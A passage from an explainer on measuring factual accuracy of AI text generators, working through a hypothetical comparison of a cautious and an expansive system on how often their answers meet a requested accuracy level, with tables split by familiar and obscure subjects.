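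Testing two systems at five levels on 900 questions produces 9,000 answers. At 100 seconds each, an automatic checker would need 250 hours to process them one after another. At the 2023 rate of $4 per biography, human checking would cost $36,000. A sensible compromise is to run the automatic checker on every answer and have people check only the sample used to measure its errors.

### A cautious and an expansive system

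Suppose a tester gives a cautious system and an expansive one the same 1,000 questions, half about familiar subjects and half about obscure ones. The user needs answers in which at least 90% of the claims are correct. People have corrected the checker's verdicts, and the tester leaves out trivial and repeated claims when counting. The cautious system averages six claims per answer. The expansive one averages 15 at a requested level of 0.9 and 11 at 1.0.

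| System and requested level | Answered | Answers at least 90% correct | Share of all claims correct | Correct claims per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, 0.9 | 800 | 640 (80%) | 0.93 | 4.5 |
| Expansive, 0.9 | 980 | 588 (60%) | 0.90 | 13.2 |
| Expansive, 1.0 | 950 | 760 (80%) | 0.93 | 9.7 |

At a request of 0.9, the cautious system has much better adherence than the expansive one, 80% against 60%, but the expansive system gives about three times as many correct claims. The two measures therefore favor different systems, and neither shows how the systems would compare if they were equally strict.

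The last row shows that with a request of 1.0, the expansive system's claims are as accurate as the cautious system's, and it gives more than twice as many correct ones. Its problem at 0.9 was mainly that the requested level was the wrong label for the accuracy it delivered. Both systems have 80% adherence, but this measure slightly favors the expansive system, because an answer with 11 claims can contain one error and still comply, while an answer with six can't. The share of correct claims, 0.93 for both, doesn't have this bias.

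Splitting the results by difficulty changes the picture again.

| System and requested level | Subjects | Declined | Met 0.9 | Missed 0.9 | Adherence among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, 0.9 | familiar | 20 | 396 | 84 | 83% |
| Expansive, 1.0 | familiar | 10 | 461 | 29 | 94% |
| Cautious, 0.9 | obscure | 180 | 244 | 76 | 76% |
| Expansive, 1.0 | obscure | 40 | 299 | 161 | 65% |

On familiar subjects, the expansive system gives more answers that comply and fewer that don't, so it is better however the user weighs the two. On obscure subjects, the cautious system's compliance rate is 11 points higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 18 (treating the two sets of answers as independent), but the expansive system gives 55 more answers that comply and 85 more that don't.

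If declining counts as neutral, those extra answers are worthwhile only if the harm from a failing answer is less than about two thirds of the benefit from a compliant one. A user who asks for 0.9 probably considers failures more harmful than that. A developer who can tell familiar subjects from obscure ones in advance, for example by page views, could use the expansive system at its strictest setting for the familiar subjects and the cautious system for the rest.
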